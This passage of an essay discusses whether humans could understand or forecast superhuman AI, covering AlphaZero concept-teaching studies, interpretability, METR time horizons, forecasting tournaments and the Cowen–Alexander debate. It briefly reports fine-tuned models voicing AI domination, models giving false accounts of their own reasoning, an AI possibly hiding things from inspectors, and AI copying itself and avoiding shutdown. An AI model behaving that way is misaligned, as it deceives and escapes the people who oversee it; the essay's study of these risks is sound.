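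A person can run a program without understanding it. In *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a discussion on LessWrong, one participant says that as a small child he could have learned every basic operation a computer performs, and so could have carried out any computation step by step without knowing what it was for. The theory of computation shows that a person with enough time and paper could do whatever a superintelligence does, but not whether that person would ever understand why it worked.

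Another participant in the same discussion points out how hard it would be to check Deutsch's claim. If there were a thought that no human could think, no human could notice that it was missing. Nobody can therefore confirm his view by failing to find a counterexample, though this doesn't count against it. The best evidence for his view is that humans have learned quantum mechanics with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

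### Understanding that comes too late

Even if Deutsch is right that humans can in principle understand any explanation, they might not understand it in time. Someone reading at 250 words a minute for eight hours a day gets through 120,000 words. If AI systems doing research wrote a billion words of new reasoning a day, more than 8,000 people would have to read full time just to keep up, without stopping to check a step or ask a question. Other AI systems could write summaries, but then people would have to trust the summaries. Deutsch's remedy of faster brains works only if somebody develops it before the rival intelligence arrives.

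An explanation can also be too long for anyone to follow, even if its conclusion is simple. In 2016 the computer scientists Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that however you divide the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 into two groups, at least one group will contain a Pythagorean triple, which is three whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. Their proof takes up about 200 terabytes. At six bytes per word, someone reading 120,000 words a day would need about 760,000 years to finish it.

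Mathematicians accept the proof anyway, because a computer can check it with a program short enough for people to understand. They know the conclusion is true without following the steps. A rival intelligence might prove other things to people in this way. But nobody has a program that can check whether a plan for running the economy would be good for humans, so people would have to understand such a plan themselves or take it on trust.

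Naam's general laws don't fill this gap, because they are compatible with too many futures. Landauer's principle limits how much information a computer built around the Sun could erase in a second, but the limit is the same whether the computer is simulating happy people or searching for prime numbers, and whether or not any humans are still alive. Game theory has a similar problem. Suppose two shops decide every month whether to undercut each other. If both care enough about future profits, permanent high prices, a permanent price war and many patterns in between are all stable. This result, known as the "folk theorem", applies to many kinds of repeated dealings. So even a forecaster who knew that two superintelligences were perfectly rational might not be able to tell whether they would cooperate.

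Still, people don't need to understand everything about a mind to predict what matters to them. Most dog owners don't know what it is like to follow a scent, but they can predict that their dog will go after dropped food. Bostrom pointed out in a comment on Vinge that we might likewise be unable to imagine how it feels to be a superintelligence and yet predict a lot of its behaviour.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

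Chess is one way to test how much humans can learn from a superior mind. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, was given only the rules and became far better than any human by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that many human chess concepts can be read accurately from the numbers inside its neural network. Since AlphaZero had never seen a human game, it must have arrived at something like those concepts because they are useful for playing chess. This is good evidence that a non-human mind needn't be entirely alien to humans.

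Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and humans lack. They searched its network for patterns that distinguished the lines of play it chose from the ones it rejected. Each pattern was a candidate concept, though nobody had a name for it or knew what it meant.

The researchers then checked whether each concept could be taught. They trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept, and tested whether it then chose the stronger version's moves in other positions of the same kind. This step eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They also discarded concepts that already seemed to be present in human games.

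Four grandmasters tried to learn from what was left. Each of them worked through three stages:

1. They chose moves in positions that illustrated the concepts, without help.
2. They studied positions together with the continuations AlphaZero had calculated.
3. They chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same concepts.

All four grandmasters improved between the first stage and the last, by 6 to 42 percentage points. The researchers could not explain the idea in words, so the grandmasters had to work it out from the examples, as a student might by studying a champion's games.

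Each stage had only a dozen or so positions, so a gain of 6 points amounts to about one more correct answer. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who tried the new positions without studying AlphaZero's play, so some of the improvement could have come from practice, or from learning to expect strange-looking moves. Four people are too few to rule this out. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), presents the work as showing that such teaching is possible at the highest human level, and a small study can support that.

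The AlphaZero study doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge humans could learn, because the researchers chose the concepts most likely to be teachable. The 97.6% of concepts that failed the teaching test aren't a measure of how much is beyond us either. The pupil in that test was a computer program, and some of the concepts may have been useless patterns with nothing to teach anyone. Learning some of AlphaZero's ideas is also far from being able to predict its moves, and the grandmasters would still have lost to it.

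Chess is also an easy case in some respects. Everyone knew AlphaZero's objective, the researchers could inspect its whole network, and it had no reason to mislead anybody. The grandmasters had spent most of their lives on the game. People trying to understand a rival intelligence might have none of these advantages.

### Strange minds and the single ladder

The comparison with goldfish assumes that intelligence can be ranked on a single scale, with goldfish near the bottom, humans higher up and AI above humans. In one popular version, which Vinding criticises, rats score 30, chimpanzees 60, the village idiot 90 and Einstein 100, while a future AI might score many hundreds. If this is right, the gap between humans and AI would be far larger than the gap between humans and chimpanzees.

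Vinding tests this against chess ratings. A beginner might be rated 300, while the highest rating any human has reached is 2,882. He cites estimates that perfect play would earn a rating of about 3,600, which makes the gap between a beginner and the best human more than three times the gap between the best human and perfect play. However, the best programs are rated above 3,600, so the estimate was probably too low. Perfect play does set a limit in chess, but it isn't clear that anybody is close to a limit in science or politics.

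The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the idea that minds can be ranked on a single ladder of intelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. There are a vast number of possible goals and environments, and a mind can be good at some and hopeless at others. Such a ranking would require deciding how much each ability counts, and they argue that any such decision would be arbitrary.

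A small example shows the problem. Suppose we score a human and an AI out of 10 on three tasks.

| | Chess | Translation | Folding laundry | Average | Average if laundry counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 5 | 5 | 9 | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| AI | 10 | 8 | 2 | 6.7 | 5.5 |

The AI is more intelligent by one average and less intelligent by the other, and we can't determine from the two minds which average to use. If the AI were better at all three tasks, it would be more intelligent however we weighted them. So Chilson and Schwitzgebel haven't ruled out an AI that is superior to humans in every way that matters. They think AI is more likely to remain a "strange intelligence", with superhuman abilities alongside failures that few humans would share.

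One of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's examples is image-recognition software. Researchers can make such software completely misidentify a picture by altering it in ways no human eye can detect. Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that the software is often responding consistently to real features of the picture that people can't see, though critics have taken its mistakes as proof that it understands nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare these mistakes to optical illusions, which nobody regards as proof that humans lack intelligence. Similarly, the Go program KataGo plays at a superhuman level, but a strong amateur learned to beat it by exploiting its failure to recognise rings of stones.

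Once we drop the ladder of intelligence, we can't argue that AI will be incomprehensible simply because it is many rungs above us. But an AI could be hard to understand well before it surpassed us, because it could be so unlike us. Octopuses are less intelligent than people by almost any measure, yet we struggle to work out what they want because they live so differently. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be stranger still, since it doesn't have even the needs we share with an octopus, such as finding food and a mate.

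Strange abilities also make it harder to tell when an AI has come to rival humans. People judge one another's competence from small samples, which works fairly well because human abilities tend to go together. If a job applicant can't count the letters in a word, an employer will reasonably doubt that he can write software. The same inference about an AI could be badly wrong. The opposite mistake is to assume that an AI with a high IQ score has the common sense of a person with that score. People waiting for an AI that seems human in every respect could fail to notice one that is already better than humans at most of the skills that matter for controlling events.

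### Apes did not design humans

Carlsmith pointed out that people build AI systems, whereas gorillas had no part in making humans. This difference affects how well people can understand AI, as well as how well they can control it. Developers train AI systems largely on human writing, so the systems need to represent human concepts to do well in training. Developers can also read every number inside a system, run it again from the same starting point, and change one part to see what happens. Gorillas can't study humans in this way, and neither can neuroscientists.

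People can build something without understanding it, though. In "Emergent Misalignment", Betley and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws. They expected it to write insecure code. Although they had chosen every example in the new training data, they were surprised when the model also began to say, in reply to questions unrelated to code, that AI should enslave humans. It gave malicious answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions.

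Interpretability researchers try to work out what a system is doing from the numbers inside it. In "On the Biology of a Large Language Model", Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line of verse ending in "grab it" and asked for a second line to rhyme with it. They found that the model was representing the word "rabbit" before it wrote any of the second line, which then ended with that word. When they suppressed this representation, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit", and when they inserted "green" instead, it wrote one ending in "green".

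The researchers could foresee the machine's next move, which they confirmed by changing its plan and watching the result change, but they could see only as far as the end of one line. They reported that their methods gave them a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they captured only part of what the model was doing. A person needed hours to work through a prompt of a few dozen words. Companies already have AI systems work on tasks for hours, so people would have to automate most of this analysis to keep up, probably with the help of other AI systems.

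Lindsey and colleagues also found a reason to be careful with an AI's explanations of itself. When they asked the model to add 36 and 59, one part of it estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, as children learn at school. Its explanation came from human writing about arithmetic, not from its own calculation. Training on human data can therefore make a system sound more like a human than it is.

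The same training gives AI systems a great deal of knowledge about us. Goldfish know nothing about the people who study them, but an AI system's training data may include most of what psychologists have published about human behaviour. It may also include many of the papers in which researchers explain how they inspect AI systems, and these could help a system hide something from them. People have the advantage of being able to look inside AI systems, but they will need to get much better at it before they can rely on what they see.

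## How well people have forecast AI and earlier technologies

People have predicted the effects of new technologies for centuries, and enough time has passed to check many of their predictions. Tyler Cowen appeals to this history, saying that nobody in the early days of the printing press or fossil fuels had much idea what was coming. His claim can be tested against historical evidence.

### The printing press and fossil fuels

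Johannes Gutenberg was printing books in Mainz by the early 1450s. Forty years later, the abbot Johannes Trithemius still urged monks to copy books by hand, because he expected parchment to last a thousand years and printed paper perhaps two hundred. He focused on preserving texts and did not foresee how large numbers of cheap copies would affect readers.

Berthold von Henneberg, the Archbishop of Mainz, anticipated more of printing's effects. In the mid-1480s he ordered printers to get approval before publishing German translations of religious works, because he thought uneducated readers would misunderstand them. About thirty years later, the right of ordinary people to read scripture for themselves became a central issue of the Reformation. The archbishop had identified the danger to his Church, but he could not have foreseen Martin Luther's role or that much of Germany would leave the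 Church.

The economist William Stanley Jevons made a more exact forecast about coal in 1865. Britain had mined 83.6 million tons in 1861, and output was growing by about 3.5% a year. A century of such growth would give

83.6 × 1.035¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2,607 million tons in 1961.

Jevons used this absurd figure to show that the growth would have to stop. It did, and output peaked in 1913 at just under 300 million tons. But he also wrongly expected Britain's prosperity to suffer as coal became more expensive, because he dismissed oil as a substitute.

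In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 5 or 6 °C. The best modern estimate is about 3 °C. Arrhenius thought the warming would take centuries or longer, and he welcomed it. But he had identified one of the largest effects of fossil fuels about sixty years before anyone continuously measured carbon dioxide in the air.

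So Cowen's claim is too strong, although none of these people foresaw anything like the whole result. They are also a poor sample, because historians remember Arrhenius for being right and have forgotten most of the people whose confident predictions were wrong. A fairer test requires scoring a complete list of forecasts.

### Scoring whole lists of forecasts

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright reported in 2002 that a panel of judges thought fewer than half had arrived in time. If "very likely" means a probability of 80%, about 80 should have arrived. Around 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were correct, a much higher share than for the others. Albright attributed this to steady trends in the cost and performance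 of computing, which the forecasters could extend.

The best-known of these trends is Moore's law. In 1965, Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and expected this to continue. In 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years. According to the Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, his observation held for more than 50 years. Fye and colleagues (2013) found that, in technology forecasts generally, quantitative methods beat qualitative ones and short-range forecasts beat long-range ones. Experts were better at judging whether something would happen than when.

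Scores like these depend heavily on who assigns them. The inventor Ray Kurzweil reviewed 147 of his own predictions for 2009 and judged 86% of them correct or essentially correct. The researcher Stuart Armstrong asked nine volunteers to rate 172 of Kurzweil's predictions for the same year. Of their 531 ratings, 43% were "true" or "weakly true" and 43% were "false" or "weakly false". The two lists weren't identical, but much of the gap probably comes from vague wording that a sympathetic reader can count as correct.

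A hit rate also means little unless we know how hard the predictions were. Someone can score 100% by predicting only obvious things, such as that there will still be wars and taxes. A useful score compares forecasters with a simple rule, such as assuming that nothing changes, but few people who scored old forecasts made this comparison.

### METR's measure of AI ability

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, introduced a version of Moore's law for AI in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The researchers timed human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's "50% time horizon" is how long human experts take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

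To find it, the researchers fit a curve to the model's successes and failures. The curve can be written as

P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time the task takes a human, h is the horizon, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t = h, the probability is 1/2. For an 80% chance of success, t must equal h × 0.25^(1/β). With β at about 0.86, that is a fifth of h, which is roughly the gap METR found in 2025. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would then have an 80% horizon of about two and a half hours.

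Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these rounded values:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

In March 2025 METR estimated that the horizon had been doubling about every seven months. At that rate, it would have doubled twice in the 14 months between o1 and Opus 4.6, from 40 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes. METR's range for Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours, so even the low end was nearly twice the extrapolated value. Anyone who extended the trend would have correctly predicted continued fast growth but underestimated the rate.

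Expecting a sudden jump would also have been a mistake. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had seen fairly good arguments that the horizon might reach 8 hours by August 2025, but it reached about 3. He concluded in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) that progress that year was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate. After METR revised its tasks in January 2026, the LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* estimated that the horizon had recently been growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. It hadn't slowed by November 2026. Citing The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is also about tenfold a year.

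By then METR had reached the limits of its test. Measuring a model requires tasks that it can do and tasks that it can't, and Opus 4.6 was already solving some of the hardest ones. METR's David Rein called the result "extremely noisy". The next leading model, Claude Mythos, scored around 16 hours, close to the most that the tasks could measure, so METR added much longer ones. On the new set, according to Faisal, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra finish work that takes a person about a week. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still warn in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities "are getting harder to measure".

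Critics question what the horizon means even where METR can measure it:

- Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that success half the time on software tasks shows neither reliability nor general ability.
- Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that the tasks are unrealistic, since a computer can score them all and few of them punish mistakes, and that METR timed only a small and biased sample of people.
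- Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has units of equal size. Without such units, nobody can say whether going from one hour to two is as big an improvement as going from one week to two.

METR has tried to meet the second objection by adding open-ended tasks. In one, AI models designed new tests for AI, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than METR's trend would suggest. He reports that between June and October 2026 OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly than the trend. The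 trend has therefore predicted results on METR's own kind of task well, but it is a much less certain guide to what AI can do in an office or laboratory.

### Experts, superforecasters and benchmarks

Instead of extending a line, one can ask people. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants, some of them experts on particular dangers and others "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on short-range questions. By 2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what then happened in AI:

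| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same advances in language models produced all four results, so both groups made one large mistake about the speed of AI rather than four separate ones. If the results had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures (0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023) and 1 in 500 by the experts'.

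The participants also overestimated at least one technology, machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. The median forecasts for the amount captured by 2024 were 0.32 million tonnes from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, individuals in both groups did worse than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend.

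Some later forecasts of benchmark scores were too high. Respondents to an AI Digest survey expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, to reach 88% by the end of 2025, but it reached 81%. They also underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who took part, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that she too had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. So forecasters cannot correct their predictions simply by assuming that AI always moves faster than people expect.

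### Predicting the date

Dates have been much harder to predict than scores. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Vinge's guess that superhuman intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030 could still prove right.

Forecasts in recent surveys also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans. The combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2047, 13 years sooner than in a similar survey a year before. When they asked instead about machines that could fully automate every occupation, which is nearly the same achievement, the forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116.

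The AI Futures Project, a small group, has published more detailed forecasts than almost anyone else. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent during 2027. Co-author Eli Lifland said in the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026) that the timing roughly matched lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate when they started writing. The rest was meant to be as plausible as such a detailed story can be, though any added detail makes a forecast less likely to come true.

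The group then moved its forecasts later, and then earlier again. In December 2025 its model gave central dates of May 2031 for an AI that could do nearly all software development and July 2034 for superintelligence (一色, 2026, *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*). By April 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his own median for the software-development AI from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because coding agents had improved faster than expected (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that an AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down.

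The November change was mainly due to a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the increase to AI. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at less than 4%. But the estimate covers only one company, and Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's published report leaves out some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions.

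If one report can move a group's central date by a year or more, neither the old date nor the new one is very firm, even though it is sensible to change a forecast when new evidence arrives. Naam looked at evidence from other companies over the same months and thinks the group's dates are far too early.

### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* made many checkable predictions, including a few about business, government and public life. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the 2025 predictions in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each quantity, they compared the actual pace of progress with the scenario's, so a score of 1 meant exactly on pace and 0.5 meant half as fast.

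They found that the numbers had moved at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. If that pace continued, the scenario's leap from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, instead of taking place within 2027. Some of the individual results were:

- **Revenue:** OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- **Valuation:** The scenario had a leading company worth $500 billion by June 2025. OpenAI got there in October.
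- **Software:** The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, which is 2.5 of the expected 13 points.

Lifland and Kokotajlo got 65% by averaging within each category first, so that computing power would not dominate. Averaging all 15 predictions directly gives 75%, but seven of them are about computing power. Their choice is reasonable, and it also gave the less flattering result.

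They graded predictions made in words more generously. The scenario said that AI assistants that order food or manage a spreadsheet would appear in mid-2025 but struggle to become popular, and they counted this as correct. They also counted a passage on how companies train AI to follow written rules, while admitting that it was already true when they published it. They marked the scenario wrong on the race between companies, because it put the leading company three to nine months ahead and they judged the real lead to be at most two months.

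Hardly any of these are the kind of effect on society that matters to Cowen. A closer example is the scenario's prediction that the American military would start signing contracts directly with the leading AI company in early 2026. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, points out that Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It also notes that a story is hard to score, because nobody can count all its details or say how close each one came.

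Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like" (2021), was also more accurate about technology than about society. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls it almost entirely right but lists some errors. Kokotajlo expected AI to beat humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda, which did not happen. He correctly predicted that AI would be able to write persuasive text, but not how much difference the text would make. This scenario gets attention partly because it did well, so it cannot show how reliable such scenarios usually are.

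### Eight weeks of argument about catastrophe

None of the forecasts discussed so far are about the fate of humanity. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. The organizers wondered whether the two groups still disagreed because they hadn't listened to each other for long enough.

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed strongly. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes the project, in which 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried experts spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing online and in video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. They were asked whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined more narrowly than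 most writers define it. It meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for a million years. A future in which billions of people lived comfortably under permanent machine control would not have counted.

The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of even this small change came from the discussion. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

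Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. They also expected AI to become similarly capable. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median worried participant gave 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding the future, with a median answer of 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics.

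The two sides disagreed partly about what to compare AI with. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the large animals that died out as humans spread. The worried group also trusted long theoretical arguments more. The participants' own forecasts suggest that evidence about AI systems won't settle the disagreement quickly. They looked for questions with answers due by 2030 that would bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of one sceptic and one worried participant, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

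The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a median 30% chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI, and the worried group gave 40%. These outcomes included a halving of the population and very low wellbeing, so they were much broader than existential catastrophe. Some sceptics also thought that a 1% risk of catastrophe would be high.

### What the numbers are worth

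The final medians, 20% and 0.12%, differ by a factor of about 170. Both came from careful people with access to the same arguments, so the medians summarize what each group believes and aren't measurements like a horizon of 12 hours.

Combining the figures doesn't produce a better measurement either. The ordinary average is about 10%. Forecasters often average odds instead, by multiplying them and taking the square root. The odds are 0.20/0.80 = 0.25 and 0.0012/0.9988 ≈ 0.0012, which gives

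√(0.25 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.017,

or a probability of about 1.7%. Choosing between two respectable methods of averaging therefore changes the answer nearly sixfold. Wording matters as well. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. Others, asked about this happening because humans could not control advanced AI, gave a median of 10%, although that is only one of the ways it could happen.

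The Forecasting Research Institute found no sign that good forecasters of AI's abilities tended to agree about the danger. In the tournament, the correlation between accuracy on the 38 short-range questions and beliefs about long-term risks was close to zero. The superforecasters' poor forecasts of AI benchmark results are a reason to distrust their sense of how fast AI will improve, and perhaps to expect a dangerous system sooner than they do, but a much weaker reason to think that such a system would kill people.

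Rosenberg and colleagues list four things the groups disagreed about: how soon AI will be far beyond humans in every field, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. Only the first is mainly about what AI can do. METR's series can help with that question because METR has measured many models and new ones arrive every few months. No one has watched a society deal with an intelligence greater than its own, so there are no past forecasts of the other three to score.

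The simple rules that did so well in the tournament don't help here. "No change" is a good forecast in most years, and it has been right about human extinction every year so far, but it would have the same record the year before an extinction.

Waiting until 2100 might not settle the argument either. If no catastrophe has happened by then, the sceptics will have given that result a probability of 99.88% and the worried group 80%. Someone who began equally unsure which group to believe should then give the sceptics' view a probability of

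0.9988/(0.9988 + 0.80) ≈ 56%.

People could learn far more from how AI systems behave in the meantime than from the fact that humanity survived. A catastrophe would strongly support the worried group's forecasts, but there may be no survivors to score them.

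## Whether total uncertainty is a reason for calm

Careful people have put the chance of an AI catastrophe at anything from 0.12% to 20%, a range so wide that some readers may want to give up on such forecasts. In March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, Tyler Cowen argued that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of AI, so predictions of extinction should not impress anyone much. Scott Alexander replied within days that this was a fallacy. They disagreed about what someone should believe when the evidence settles little, which is an old problem in probability theory.

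### Cowen's radical agnosticism

Cowen (2023), in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, starts from the claim that hardly any living American has experienced truly radical technological change. AI will bring such change, he thinks, and he regards most reactions to it, hopeful or fearful, as ways of coping with something people can't imagine. His argument about extinction has three steps:

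1. Nobody foresaw what fire, printing or fossil fuels would lead to, and nobody is good at predicting the medium-term or long-term effects of such technologies.
2. So all specific scenarios for AI are "pretty unlikely", including those in which everyone dies. He calls this view "radical agnosticism".
3. It is easier to destroy than to create, so it is also easier to describe a disaster than a future in which everything works. The longer people argue about the future from a blank slate, the more pessimistic they become.

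Cowen concludes that people who argue themselves into serious worry are under "an illusion of predictability", and that replying to them point by point would be a mistake. He still supports work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, and has funded some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures. Separately, he favours going ahead with AI because he thinks standing still is not an option.

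The Archbishop of Mainz and Arrhenius are counterexamples to the first step of Cowen's argument as he words it, but he could still say that nobody foresaw most of what happened.

Cowen also says in his post that he expects the good from radical technological change to outweigh the bad considerably, which is harder to square with agnosticism. If every future is a distant possibility, then so is every future in which AI does more good than harm. He presumably relies on the fact that most earlier technologies turned out well. That is reasonable, but it would mean his optimism is based on historical evidence rather than on ignorance of the future.

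### Alexander's reply

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander gave the name "safe uncertainty fallacy" to the mistake of concluding that a situation will be fine because nobody can predict anything about it. Alexander had seen people make the same mistake about when advanced AI would arrive. They had no idea when it would come and forgot that it could be soon.

Cowen never wrote that everything would be fine. A sympathetic reader could take him to mean only that speculative arguments shouldn't change anyone's mind very much. But someone who sets those arguments aside still needs some estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Cowen calls it a "distant possibility", and Alexander complains that this could mean 1%, 10% or even 33%, his own estimate at the time. Alexander found and rejected three possible arguments for going from agnosticism to a low number: a low base rate, the sheer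 number of possible futures, and the lack of proof.

### Base rates and the alien starship

A base rate is how often something happens, before anyone looks at the details of a particular case. Things that threaten to kill all humans have hardly ever done so. If a typical mammal species lasts about a million years, the chance of extinction in an average century is about 0.01%. Raising that estimate to 10% would take evidence about 1,100 times more likely to turn up if a catastrophe was coming than if it wasn't. Someone might say that no argument about such an uncertain subject could be that strong.

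Alexander asks readers to imagine that astronomers spot an alien starship, a hundred miles long, approaching Earth. Nobody would have any idea what was about to happen, but it would be absurd to put the danger at 0.01% just because humanity has survived many centuries in which no such ship appeared. He thinks it is just as absurd to reason this way about a period in which people build something more intelligent than themselves.

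The starship comparison is a good answer to anyone who infers safety from uncertainty alone. It does less to show that AI is dangerous, because we would know quite a lot about the starship. Somebody built it, they can travel between stars, and they are coming here. A person who found a plain sealed box on a beach would know less about the box, and would rightly not fear for humanity. We fear the starship because of what we know about it, so the comparison works only if AI resembles it in the ways that make it frightening. AI differs in one important way, because people are building it themselves and can test and change it as they go.

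A defender of low base rates could also use past inventions, a closer comparison than the average century. Alexander imagines someone pointing out that none of the about one hundred major inventions since agriculture has killed everyone. He counters with his figure of about 100% for successor species, so the base rate depends on which past cases someone picks.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and John Venn described it in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). Suppose an insurer wants to know the chance that a 60-year-old woman will live to 80. She smokes and runs marathons, and both her parents lived past 90. The insurer will get one figure from the records of smokers and another from those of marathon runners. A class of people who share all these traits would fit her better, but it might be too small to give a reliable figure.

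With AI, the rival classes give figures from about 0% to about 100%. Even a record of no disasters in a hundred inventions doesn't make the chance zero. The usual correction is Laplace's rule of succession. If something has happened s times in n trials, the probability that it happens next time is

P = (s + 1)/(n + 2).

With s = 0 and n = 100, the formula gives 1/102, or about 1%. It assumes that every possible rate of disaster was equally likely before the first trial.

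Users of the LessWrong forum call arguments of this kind "reference class tennis" and say that the only way to win is not to play. Alexander concludes, more mildly, that someone who relies on a base rate has to argue for it, and that Cowen hasn't. Such an argument would have to explain why the past cases turned out as they did. Most inventions did nothing until a person used them, and when they went wrong the damage was usually local. Their record is a good guide to AI to the extent that AI systems will be like that too. To find out, people would have to study AI systems and think about what more capable ones would do, which is the sort of argument Cowen wanted to avoid.

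### One possibility among many

Cowen writes that the risk of extinction is "on a par with" the other distant possibilities. Alexander thinks Cowen's reasoning is roughly that things could go a hundred ways and extinction is one of them, so its chance is 1%.

Alexander applies this reasoning to the starship. The aliens might want to study us, convert us to their religion, buy uranium for their reactor, or settle on Venus because they like the heat. They might also be long dead. If the list is long enough and every possibility gets equal weight, the probability that "the aliens kill all humans" falls to 1%. Doubling the list would lower that to 0.5% without anyone learning anything about the aliens. Alexander objects that the possibilities are neither equally specific nor equally likely.

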